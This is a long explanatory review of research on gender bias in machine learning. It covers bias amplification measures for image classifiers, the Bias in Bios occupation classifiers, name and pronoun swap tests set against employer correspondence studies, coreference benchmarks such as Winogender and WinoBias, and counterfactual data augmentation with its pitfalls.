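The correction removed 40.5% of the amplification on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with almost no loss in recognition accuracy. It worked less well on individual cases such as cooking, where men's share of the people labelled as cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The correction was designed to match the gender ratio in the training data rather than produce an equal split, so even a perfect correction would have labelled two-thirds of cooks as women.

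### How much comes from having to choose

Zhao and colleagues counted only the model's final choices. Jia, Meng and colleagues repeated the imSitu experiment in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) and also counted the model's probabilities. If the model gave an image a 60% chance of showing a woman cooking and a 40% chance of showing a man cooking, they added 0.6 to the women's total and 0.4 to the men's. Counting only the final choice would add 1 to the women's total and nothing to the men's.

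Mean amplification was 0.097 in the model's final choices and 0.032 in its probabilities. About two-thirds of the amplification therefore came from having to choose, but the probabilities were already more skewed than the training labels. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the amplification in them almost disappeared, while the mean in the final choices fell only to 0.067.

It isn't clear why the probabilities were skewed. Jia and colleagues noticed that the probabilities became more extreme as the model began to overfit, or learn quirks of its training examples that don't apply to new ones. They suspected that overfitting was a major cause. Their figure for final choices is about twice the 0.050 that Zhao and colleagues reported, although both papers used the same image collection and definition. The comparison within Jia and colleagues' paper is therefore more reliable than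 either figure alone.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of generating a translation from a model. Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence. When translating from German to English, sampling produced 35% of the uses of "she" that appeared in the human translations, and beam search produced 4%. Beam search sometimes replaced "she" with a male pronoun but never did the reverse.

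Some of the difference in that comparison may come from shorter training, because Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data to give both systems the same overall quality score. But fully trained models also used the more common pronoun more often, whether or not it was male, as the method moved from sampling words towards choosing the most probable ones. In translations into English, the more common pronouns were male. In translations into German, the more common one was "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you", and the output shifted towards it.

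However, frequency doesn't fully explain how text generators assign gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that speech translation models did not simply give each term the gender it most often had in their training data.

### Problems with the first measure

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) used Zhao and colleagues' released COCO predictions to show that the original measure could give misleading results.

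One problem with the original measure arises because COCO has about 2.5 images of men for every image of a woman. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as a male object. But men appear in 71% of all the images, so an oven makes a man less likely. The model reduced men's share of the oven images by another 10 points. The measure counts this as a reduction in bias (−0.10), even though the model strengthened the link between women and ovens.

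The original measure also can't show which label influenced the other. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. This could happen because the model predicted keyboards too often in images of men, or because it labelled too many people in keyboard images as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked the predictions against the correct labels and found that the model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the images of men, when 0.32% had one. But it labelled 78% of the people in keyboard images as men, when 70% were. The fault was therefore in how the model recognised gender, and better keyboard detection would not have fixed it.

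The scores can also be inconsistent. Suppose that 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men in a dataset are painting. One model labels every woman correctly but never labels a man as painting. Women's share of painters rises from 80% to 100%, for a score of 0.20. Another model labels every man correctly but labels every woman as painting. Women's share rises only to 83% (50 of 60), for a score of 0.033. Each model makes ten mistakes, all in line with the stereotype, yet one score is six times the other.

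Wang and Russakovsky's most damaging finding for the original COCO result is that it depended largely on the cut-off for answering "man". The model gave this answer for 75.6% of images, although only 71.2% showed men. Adjusting the cut-off so that these shares matched reduced mean amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the corpus-level correction had only reduced it to 0.021. This suggests that most of the average effect in COCO came from the model answering "man" too often in general, rather than from exaggerated stereotypes about particular objects. The average doesn't show how much individual objects changed, because increases and decreases can cancel out.

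#### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky proposed a replacement that calculates each direction separately. In simplified notation, for a gender a and a task t (an activity or object), it is:

directional amplification = average of s(a, t) × Δ(a, t) over all pairs of a and t

The sign s is +1 if the gender and the task appear together more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise. This takes account of how many men and women the dataset contains. The change Δ depends on the direction:

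- From gender to task: Δ = P(model predicts t | person is a) − P(t is true | person is a)
- From task to gender: Δ = P(model predicts a | t is true) − P(person is a | t is true)

Suppose 75% of the women in a dataset and 25% of the men are painting, but a model labels 90% of the women and 15% of the men as painting. The change is +0.15 for women and −0.10 for men. The change for men counts as +0.10 because men and painting appear together less often than they would by chance. The amplification from gender to task is the average of the two, 0.125.

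The two measures disagree most clearly in an experiment on COCO images. The researchers trained models to predict both objects and gender from the original images, images with the people partly obscured, and images with the people completely covered.

| Measure | People visible | Partly obscured | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measure | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Gender to task | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
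| Task to gender | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

By the original measure, hiding people makes amplification worse. According to the directional figures, this is because a model that can't see a person has to guess the gender from the objects, even though gender then has less influence on which objects it reports. A developer who only wanted to recognise objects could remove the task-to-gender problem by not asking the model to predict gender. Wang and Russakovsky argue that this is usually the right solution, because few applications have a good reason to guess anyone's gender.

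They also warn that amplification can vary considerably between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, even when accuracy hardly changes. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars. Zhao and colleagues also gave no error bars for their averages, so it is hard to know how reliable a difference such as 0.050 against 0.036 is.

The directional measure is still in use. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), for instance, adapts it to programs that grade the work of students learning English. Neither version works directly on word vectors, which produce no labels to count, so testing whether vectors amplify the bias in their corpus requires other methods.

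#### Guessing gender from the output

Both measures count how often labels appear together, so they can miss a skew that nobody has labelled. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) instead measures how well a second program can guess a person's gender from the labels. The model has amplified the connection with gender if the program guesses better from the model's output than from the true labels with enough random errors added to make them equally accurate.

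Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of imSitu with equal numbers of men and women for every activity. The second program guessed gender correctly 54% of the time from the true labels, barely better than chance, and 75% of the time from the output of a model trained on the balanced images. The latter figure was 21.6 percentage points higher than for labels as accurate as the model's output, about the same as the 20.5-point gap for unbalanced data. They suggest that unlabelled details are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, so the model would then report more women cooking, even though the cooking images were balanced.

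The comparison was slightly uneven because the second program received a numerical score for each activity from the model, but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Scores contain more information, which could account for some of the excess. The method also can't separate the two directions. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, proposed a version that can, and that is less sensitive to the choice of guessing program.

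### What makes amplification stronger or weaker

Photographs of people differ in too many ways for a controlled experiment, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took collections of small images of clothes, animals and other objects and divided the categories at random into two classes. They then inverted some of the images, in one setting 20% of one class and 80% of the other, and trained models to tell the classes apart. Inversion played the role of gender because it was unrelated to what an image showed but helped predict its class. They measured amplification from group to class with the directional formula.

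The models didn't amplify bias when the groups were evenly divided between the classes. They consistently did when the groups were unevenly divided but not completely separated, and amplification generally grew with the skew until the separation was almost complete. This pattern fits what Zhao and colleagues found for heavily skewed verbs and objects.

Very small models amplified the skew most. Hall and colleagues suggest that these models couldn't learn to recognise the objects well and relied on the inversion, which is easy to detect. Amplification was lowest for medium-sized models and rose again for the largest, which could learn both kinds of clue and use the inversion to become more confident. Accuracy kept rising as the models got deeper and wider, so the most accurate models weren't the ones that amplified the skew least. For weight decay, a training setting that limits how closely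 a model can fit its examples, the value that gave the least amplification was nearly three times the one that gave the highest accuracy. A developer may therefore sometimes have to choose between lower amplification and higher accuracy.

More training data usually reduced amplification. Amplification was also low with very small training sets, probably because the models hadn't yet learned the skew.

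Overconfidence was only weakly connected with amplification. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Among the larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among the smaller ones, amplification fell as overconfidence increased.

The clearest result is that models amplified the skew when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Early in training, the models quickly became accurate on images that fitted the skew and did badly on the rest, so amplification was high. It fell as they learned to recognise the objects and accuracy improved. Hall and colleagues then reversed the roles, asking models to detect whether an image was inverted, with the type of object as the group. These models reduced the skew at first. In another experiment, the researchers blended a picture showing the class with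 one showing the group. Amplification appeared when the group picture was more visible and grew as the class picture faded.

Text about people often has a similar imbalance, because a pronoun is much easier to recognise than a person's suitability for a job is to judge from a few paragraphs. If the result also holds for text, models would be most likely to exaggerate gender patterns in tasks where the correct answer is hard to determine. This is only an analogy, because Hall and colleagues tested only image classifiers with two classes and two groups.

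#### Many weak clues

A model can give one answer too often even when its training data contain equal numbers of each. Leino and colleagues traced this to weak clues, which are details only slightly more common with one answer than with the other. Suppose a program trained on equal numbers of letters by women and by men has to decide whether a woman or a man wrote an unsigned letter. There is one strong clue for each gender and a thousand weak ones, nearly all of which point to women. With limited data, the usual training method gives each weak clue slightly too much weight. Because most of these small errors favour "woman", they add up, and the program gives that answer too often.

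In an artificial dataset built this way, with no gender in it, the classifier chose the favoured answer about 74% of the time instead of the correct 50%. The excess shrank as the researchers added training examples. This excess was avoidable, unlike the amplification in the most accurate classifier. When they removed weak clues from a model that judged whether celebrities' photographs were "attractive", the excess of the more common answer fell from 7.7 percentage points to 0.2, and accuracy rose slightly. Balancing the number of examples is therefore not always enough, because their details can be unbalanced too.

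Leino and colleagues measured how often a model chose each answer, not how it treated men and women. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024), a mathematical study of when amplification arises, uses the term in yet another sense. It applies the term when a single model for two groups has a larger gap in error between them than two separate models would have. Such a model could perform much worse for women without producing output more stereotyped than its training data.

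### From photographs to text

Amplification is harder to measure when a model completes sentences, because there is often no correct answer to compare with. Wang and Russakovsky tested a version of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on sentences that combined occupations with pronouns. They kept the model's answers the same and changed only the baseline:

| Baseline for pronouns, given an occupation | Amplification score |
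|---|---|
| Even split between "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Even split between "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.037 (± 0.031) |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 |

Only the comparison with Wikipedia comes close to testing amplification in the strict sense, because BERT learned from Wikipedia, though also from other text. In that comparison the effect was small, and its error range almost reached zero. The model still favoured "he" overall, which exaggerated the skew in some occupations and reduced it in others, so the negative score for labour statistics doesn't show that the model was fair to everyone.

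#### Bias in Bios

Sorting text into categories avoids the problem, because each item has a known answer. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the most influential dataset for this, *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for biographies that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Since people usually write online biographies in the third person, the pronouns indicated the subject's gender, though only as male or female.

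The researchers removed the first sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One classifier used only which words were present, another used the average of their word vectors, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order. Recruiters might use similar programs to search for candidates.

For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the true positive rate, the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies. The gender gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men. The word-presence classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

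Across the 28 occupations, the larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers recognised women in it compared with men. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for all three classifiers. A search would therefore tend to miss a larger share of whichever gender was the minority in an occupation.

#### How a classifier can compound an imbalance

Because of this pattern, a classifier can make an imbalance worse without ever comparing men with women. In the test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women. Among 1,000 such surgeons, there would be 146 women and 854 men. The classifier would correctly identify about 80 of the women (54.5%) and 606 of the men (71%). Women would then make up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that this always happens when a gender is both in the minority and less likely to be recognised:

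women's share after classification = women's share before × (true positive rate for women / true positive rate for everyone)

They call this compounding. It is closely related to amplification but counts only the surgeons the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter would also see people the classifier had mistaken for surgeons, and the 11.6% doesn't include them.

The effect could build up if each round of selection determined who was available for the next. If the recognition rates for surgeons stayed the same, women's share would fall to about 9% after a second round and 7% after a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a simulation in which the gap in recognition rates changed with the imbalance, and the minority gender's share still shrank each round. The simulation shows what would happen if a classifier alone decided who stayed in a profession. It isn't a forecast, because real hiring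 involves many other decisions and new people enter every profession.

Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But the remaining gaps still correlated with the existing imbalance, at 0.71 to 0.74. A separate program guessed the subject's gender correctly from the edited biographies 65–68% of the time, in a sample where chance would give 50%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" revealed gender, and many other words were more weakly associated with it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in content, because men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different areas or describe themselves differently.

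A gap in recognition rates therefore doesn't prove that a classifier would treat two identical biographies differently. To test that, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, switched the remaining gender words (for instance, "she" to "he") and ran the classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-presence classifier, 12.2% with the word vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. Some female rappers were recognised as rappers only after the switch to male words, and the word-presence classifier had originally labelled 14.7% of them as models. A few of the changes could be due to the missing names rather than the switched words.

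Researchers still use these biographies to test language models, as in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026). Newer models don't always favour the majority gender. In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter asked five models to match German job titles to official occupation codes, using the male and female forms of each title (such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for "author"). The two forms produced different lists of suggested codes for 54–82% of the pairs, depending on the model and the descriptions it used. OpenAI's model was usually more accurate for the female forms, by up to 18 percentage points, while IBM's was largely balanced. The test used only 39 pairs, so 18 points is a difference of seven titles.

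## 2018–2022: tests that change only a name or a gender word

Real biographies of men and women differ in more than gender, so a gap in how well a program handles them could have several causes. A swap test rules out most of these by comparing two inputs that are identical except for a name or a gender word.

Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined such a comparison between John's and Mary's web pages. Carnegie Mellon University's directory had 127 nearly identical pages for computer science research students, and only the names differed. Word vectors would help a search engine here by connecting the query "phd student" with pages that use the phrase "graduate research assistant". But if John's page then ranked above Mary's, only the name could explain the difference.

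A swap test compares a program's response to one version of a page with its response to the other, so interpreting the result doesn't require counting the computer scientists in the training corpus. Because the test doesn't measure the corpus, it can reveal unequal treatment but can't show whether a model has reproduced or amplified a skew in the training data.

### Testing employers with invented applicants

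Social scientists have sent invented job applications to employers since at least 1970. The best-known of these correspondence studies is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). The two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively African American name and the other a distinctively white name.

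Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. In this sample, a white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment was about race, and they used almost only women's names for administrative and clerical jobs, but both men's and women's names for sales jobs. Combining their figures gives callback rates in sales of about 7.6% for women and 7.4% for men, a difference that chance could easily produce.

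Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, up to eight for each job. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. They contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate, and the researchers could rule out an average gender gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points.

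Companies differed widely around that average. After allowing for chance, the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies, with some favouring men and others women. Clothing shops tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. Kline and colleagues estimated that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly 60% of the replies that applicants lost because of their gender. Identifying individual offenders was much harder, and only one company, a clothing retailer that discriminated against men, met their standard of proof.

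A woman's name raised the contact rate by about 0.7 percentage points if it suggested that the applicant was white, and lowered it by about the same amount if it suggested that she was Black. A study that used only white names might therefore have concluded that employers slightly preferred women.

Employers would become suspicious if the same résumé arrived twice under different names, so correspondence studies vary the résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences over thousands of applications. With a computer program, a researcher can submit the same text twice, changing only the name, and see whether an individual decision changes.

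### How a swap test works

A swap test starts with a template, such as "NAME has managed a warehouse for six years and is applying to be head of operations." The researcher chooses lists of men's and women's names that are as similar as possible in other respects, and fills in the template to make pairs. Any pronouns have to change with the name. The program then processes both versions, and the researcher calculates the average difference:

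average difference = (1 / number of pairs) × sum of (result for the woman's version − result for the man's version)

The result may be a score or a yes-or-no decision, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For decisions, the researcher can also calculate the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

Suppose a program decides whether to offer interviews to 500 applicants, and a researcher submits each application once with a man's name and once with a woman's:

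| | Man's version accepted | Man's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version accepted | 180 | 20 |
| Woman's version rejected | 40 | 260 |

The program accepts 220 of the men's versions (44%) and 200 of the women's (40%), so the average difference is −4 percentage points. The decision flips in 60 pairs (12%). The man gets the interview in 40 of those pairs and the woman in the other 20.

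Could this be chance? If the program had no overall preference, the 60 flips should divide roughly 30–30. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual division is, using only the pairs that flipped:

(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 6.0

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so there is reasonably good evidence that the program favours men. The size of the preference is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 1 to 7 percentage points.

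This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 500 pairs came from only 50 job advertisements, a single odd advertisement could affect ten pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of 14 language models, uses McNemar's test but also recalculates the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements.

The flip rate and the average difference can give opposite impressions. If the 60 flips had divided 30–30, the average difference would be zero, although 12% of applicants would still have received a different decision under another name. Some programs also give different answers to identical input. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore compare the effect of a swap with the effect of running the same text again. If repeat runs changed 10% of the decisions in the example, most of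 the 12% flip rate could be noise. Noise alone would rarely produce a 40–20 division, though, because random changes favour each side about equally.

### Text swaps and counterfactual fairness

Researchers often call the second version of a text a counterfactual, but the word has a stricter meaning in the study of cause and effect. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group, with everything that follows from group membership changed too. In simplified notation:

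P(Ŷ = y if A were a | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′ | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the decision, A is the characteristic (such as gender), and X is everything else known about the person. A decision is counterfactually fair if the equation holds for every outcome y and every alternative value a′ of A.

Suppose Anna's application shows a two-year break after she had children. A text swap changes "Anna" to "Adam" but keeps the break. A program that deducts points for career breaks would treat both versions alike and pass the swap test. But if Anna had been a man, she might never have taken the break, so the program could fail the stricter test.

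The stricter test requires a causal model of how gender affects careers, education and whatever else appears in the application. People can reasonably disagree about that model, and data often can't settle which version is right. A swap test needs no such model, which is much of its appeal, but it detects only reactions to the words the researcher changes. A program that never receives names or gender words would pass automatically, even if it could infer gender from the rest of the text, as classifiers did with the online biographies.

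### Whom does "she" refer to?

In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that badly injures his son. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, but most people reportedly don't think of that.

Rudinger and colleagues used the same idea to test coreference programs, which work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one of their sentences, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". "She" must be the paramedic, and changing the word to "he" should not change the answer. They wrote 120 templates for 60 occupations and varied the pronouns and wording to produce 720 sentences, called the Winogender schemas. A majority of crowd workers agreed with the intended answer for all but two of the sentences.

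Changing "he" to "she" altered the answer in 68% of pairs for a program built from hand-written rules, 28% for a statistical program and 13% for a neural network. All three linked "he" to the person with the named occupation more often than they linked "she". The rule-based program made this link for 72% of sentences with "he" and 29% with "she", and the neural network made it for 87% and 80%.

The programs also did worse when the correct answer went against the occupation's gender majority. In those cases, the neural network's accuracy on female pronouns fell from 50.8% to 36.7%. Even 50.8% is poor for sentences that people find easy, so the network probably relied on superficial clues much of the time.

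*WinoPron* (2024) criticises the original analysis for treating different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him", as equivalent. In its tests, programs did worse on object forms such as "him", so some errors on the schemas may be due more to grammar than to gender.

#### Two occupations in one sentence

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who had measured amplification in photographs, published a similar test at about the same time in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (2018). Their WinoBias collection has 3,160 sentences, each mentioning two people by their jobs. It covers 40 occupations, from carpenter (2% women) to secretary (95%).

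Some of the sentences require knowledge of the world. An invented example would be "The carpenter phoned the secretary because she needed the office keys." In others, grammar alone gives the answer, as in "The carpenter phoned the secretary and then thanked her for the keys", where "her" can't be the carpenter. The researchers compared scores on sentences where the correct answer matched the majority gender in the occupation with scores on sentences where it didn't. The scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrong links:

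| Program | Knowledge needed: fits stereotype | Knowledge needed: goes against it | Gap | Gap when grammar is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39 | 21 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 11 | 16 |
| Neural network | 76.0 | 49.4 | 27 | 14 |

The average gap was 21.1 points. Gender mattered much less on ordinary documents. Swapping the genders throughout a standard set of test documents lowered the neural network's score only from 66.4 to 65.9, and the statistical program's from 61.3 to 60.3. Ordinary documents usually contain other clues about whom a pronoun refers to, and WinoBias deliberately removes most of them. WinoBias is therefore better evidence of what a program relies on when clues are scarce than of how often it makes mistakes in practice.

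Both groups warn that their sentences can show bias but can't rule it out. A program might do well on short sentences covering 60 occupations and still treat men and women differently elsewhere.

### Testing 219 emotion-rating systems

Most early studies tested only a few systems, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 that 50 teams had entered in a competition to rate the emotion in tweets. Each system gave scores from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or how positive the writer felt. The teams also had to run their systems on a second set of sentences, and learned its purpose only after the competition.

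That set was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 short sentences made from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with PERSON was heartbreaking." PERSON stands for a phrase like "my mom" or "my dad", or for one of 40 first names. For each system, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores. They set a strict threshold for significance because testing 219 systems for both gender and race bias at the usual 5% level would produce about 22 false alarms even if every system were unbiased.

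| Score | Systems rating female versions higher | Systems rating male versions higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Positive feeling | 22 | 9 | 5 |

About three-quarters or more of the systems consistently rated one gender higher. The differences were usually small, averaging no more than 0.03 in the systems with a significant bias, although the scores for one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. With so many pairs, even a tiny preference can be statistically significant. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether differences of this size would matter in a real product.

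The systems without a significant difference weren't necessarily the fairest. For anger, their scores differed by about 0.04 on average in each direction, roughly twice as much as in the systems that consistently favoured one gender. These larger differences cancelled out and, as with the employers, an average near zero can hide a good deal of unequal treatment. Most of the systems without a significant difference also rated ordinary tweets poorly.

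A simple program that learned only from the competition's labelled tweets rated male versions higher for anger, which suggests that the tweets themselves were skewed. But among the competing systems, more rated the female versions higher. Many of these systems used word lists or models trained on other text, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest that such resources and different learning methods can strengthen, hide or reverse a bias in the training data.

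### Training on swapped text

Researchers can also use the same swap to balance training data. Suppose a corpus uses "she" for 80 nurses and "he" for 20. A copy with the genders swapped uses "she" for 20 and "he" for 80, so the two together have 100 of each. Training on both gives a model no statistical basis for linking nursing to either gender. This method, called counterfactual data augmentation, is designed to produce an even split rather than match the proportions in the original corpus or the workforce.

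Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, measured bias in two coreference programs and a small language model by swapping "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late." For each occupation, they calculated the average difference between the scores for "he" and "she", then averaged the absolute values of these differences across all occupations.

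For the language model, they compared the probability of an occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". In their example, the natural logarithm of the probability of "doctor" was −9.72 after "he" and −9.77 after "she". The difference of 0.05 means "doctor" was about 5% more likely after "he". Because the pronoun comes first, the result doesn't depend on how often the corpus uses each pronoun overall.

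| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Performance before | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference program 1 | 3.00 | 1.03 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Coreference program 2 | 2.95 | 0.93 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| Language model | 0.054 | 0.029 | 83.4 | 84.0 |

Higher performance scores are better for the coreference programs, while lower scores are better for the language model. Augmentation removed about two-thirds of the measured bias from the coreference programs and nearly half from the language model, while barely reducing performance. However, the test was favourable to augmentation because the researchers used similar swaps to train the models and to measure their bias.

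Removing the gender direction from word vectors worked less well. In one coreference program, removing it before training reduced bias by only 15%, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the program had relearned the associations. Removing it from the language model after training made the model useless, and its prediction error score (perplexity) rose from 83 to 1,128. Combining augmentation with removal after training made a coreference program favour women.

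Lu and colleagues also found that bias grew during training as the models became better at their tasks, and concluded that the training process encourages bias. But a model that has just begun training has learned few associations, so bias would grow even if the model only reproduced the bias in its corpus. They didn't compare the final bias with the bias in the corpus, so the growth isn't evidence of amplification.

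The WinoBias paper reports similar success with swapped training data. Men made up over 80% of the people referred to mainly by gendered pronouns in its training corpus. After the researchers replaced names with codes, added swapped text and used debiased word vectors, the neural network's score on sentences that went against the stereotype rose from 49.4 to 62.8, while its score on sentences that fitted the stereotype fell from 76.0 to 63.9. The gap between the two scores shrank from 27 points to 1, and the network made about as many mistakes overall as before.

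#### Swapping names as well

Swapping only words such as "she" and "actress" leaves first names unchanged, so a name can keep much of its association with particular jobs. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, therefore swapped names too. They paired men's and women's names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicated gender. They replaced about half the documents with swapped versions, which avoids the near-duplicates created by adding a swapped copy of every document.

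They tested the method on word vectors from Wikipedia and a news archive. Only the versions that swapped names noticeably reduced how much stereotyped words clustered by gender. This suggests names carry a substantial part of the gender information in a corpus.

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes two drawbacks of augmentation. Good lists of word pairs take a lot of work to compile, and adding the swapped copy roughly doubles the training data. Researchers were still refining the method in 2026, for example in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*.

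### Sentences that can't be swapped sensibly

Swapping words from a list can produce nonsense. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives the example of a biography in which Amy, who received a Bachelor of Science, became Frank, who received a "Spinster of Science". In another biography, the swap changed "he" to "she" but left the name Mark unchanged.

The paper's alternative, a model that rewrites the text, kept Frank's Bachelor of Science but changed his Bachelor of Nursing to a Master's. In a hiring test, that error would be worse than the nonsense, because it gives one applicant a better qualification and is easy to overlook.

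The list that Lu and colleagues used also has debatable pairs, including manager–manageress and governor–matron. The more careful version of their swap leaves a gender word alone if it refers to someone named, so "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth". It also uses grammar to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his". In the language model, the careful version removed 46% of the bias and the crude one removed 85%, perhaps because the careful version changes fewer words.

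Some facts also depend on sex or gender. "She was the first woman to lead the bank" may become false after a swap, and "He is recovering from prostate cancer" becomes very unlikely. Even when both versions make sense, they can call for different responses. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain, but usually not when a young man does.

Swaps are even harder in languages where other words have to agree with a person's gender. In English, "The doctor was tired" fits anyone, but Spanish has "El médico estaba cansado" for a man and "La médica estaba cansada" for a woman. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that training data for translation need the same swap in both languages. It swaps the English sentences and translates them again by machine instead of rewriting the foreign sentences directly,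 an approach it describes as rough.

### What else a name signals

The main objection to name swaps is that names signal ethnicity, age and class as well as gender. Comparing Greg with Emily rather than with Lakisha removes the most obvious ethnic difference, but the two names may still suggest different ages or social classes.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used mothers' education in Massachusetts to check whether class could explain their results. Among all girls born there between 1970 and 1986, 83.9% of white girls and 70.2% of African-American girls had mothers who had finished high school. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, the figures were 91.7% and 61.0%, a gap more than twice as large.

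The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative within all four groups of names, but it should have been positive if employers had been reacting to class. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.60, and none was statistically significant. This is evidence against the class explanation, but not strong evidence, because each group had only nine names.

Individual names also had very different callback rates. Employers called back 9.6% of the applicants called Ebony and 7.9% of those called Emily, so a study with only those two names would have found the opposite of the overall result. Chance probably explains much of this variation, since there were only about 200 résumés for each woman's name and 70 for each man's.

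#### Famous and rare names

Language models can also associate a name with one famous person. *"You are grounded!"* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found that models often linked "Donald" to Donald Trump even when nothing in the context pointed to him. The models' continuations of "Donald is a" differed markedly from those for other names and were often more negative than average. Changing the names in reading-comprehension questions could also change a model's answers. A swap test that used Donald as a typical man's name might therefore measure the tone of political news rather than gender bias.

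Rare names cause a different problem, because a model has seen them in few contexts. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied four models, including BERT and GPT-2. Women's names and names more common among minority groups appeared less often in the training corpora. The models also adjusted their representations of rare names less to the surrounding sentence. A difference in how a model treats a common male name and a rare female name could therefore come partly from frequency. That difference can still do harm, because women and minorities are more likely to have the names that models represent poorly.

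#### How researchers choose names

The usual precaution is to use many names for each group. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and added surnames to make about 500 full names per combination. They found no clear evidence that employers responded differently to individual first names within a combination, but language models may react to individual names in ways that employers don't.

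Checking how people interpret the names also helps. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They discarded Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't recognise them as African-American names, even though birth records showed that they were distinctively so. To separate gender from ethnicity, researchers can compare men's and women's names within each ethnic group. They can also match names for frequency and typical age, and report results for each name so that readers can see whether one or two names account for the whole difference.

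Tests can also replace names with pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter", which reveal little about ethnicity or class. But Young and Matthews point out that developers train current models to respond carefully to characteristics such as race and sex, so an explicit label might produce a more guarded answer than a name would. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of a bias.

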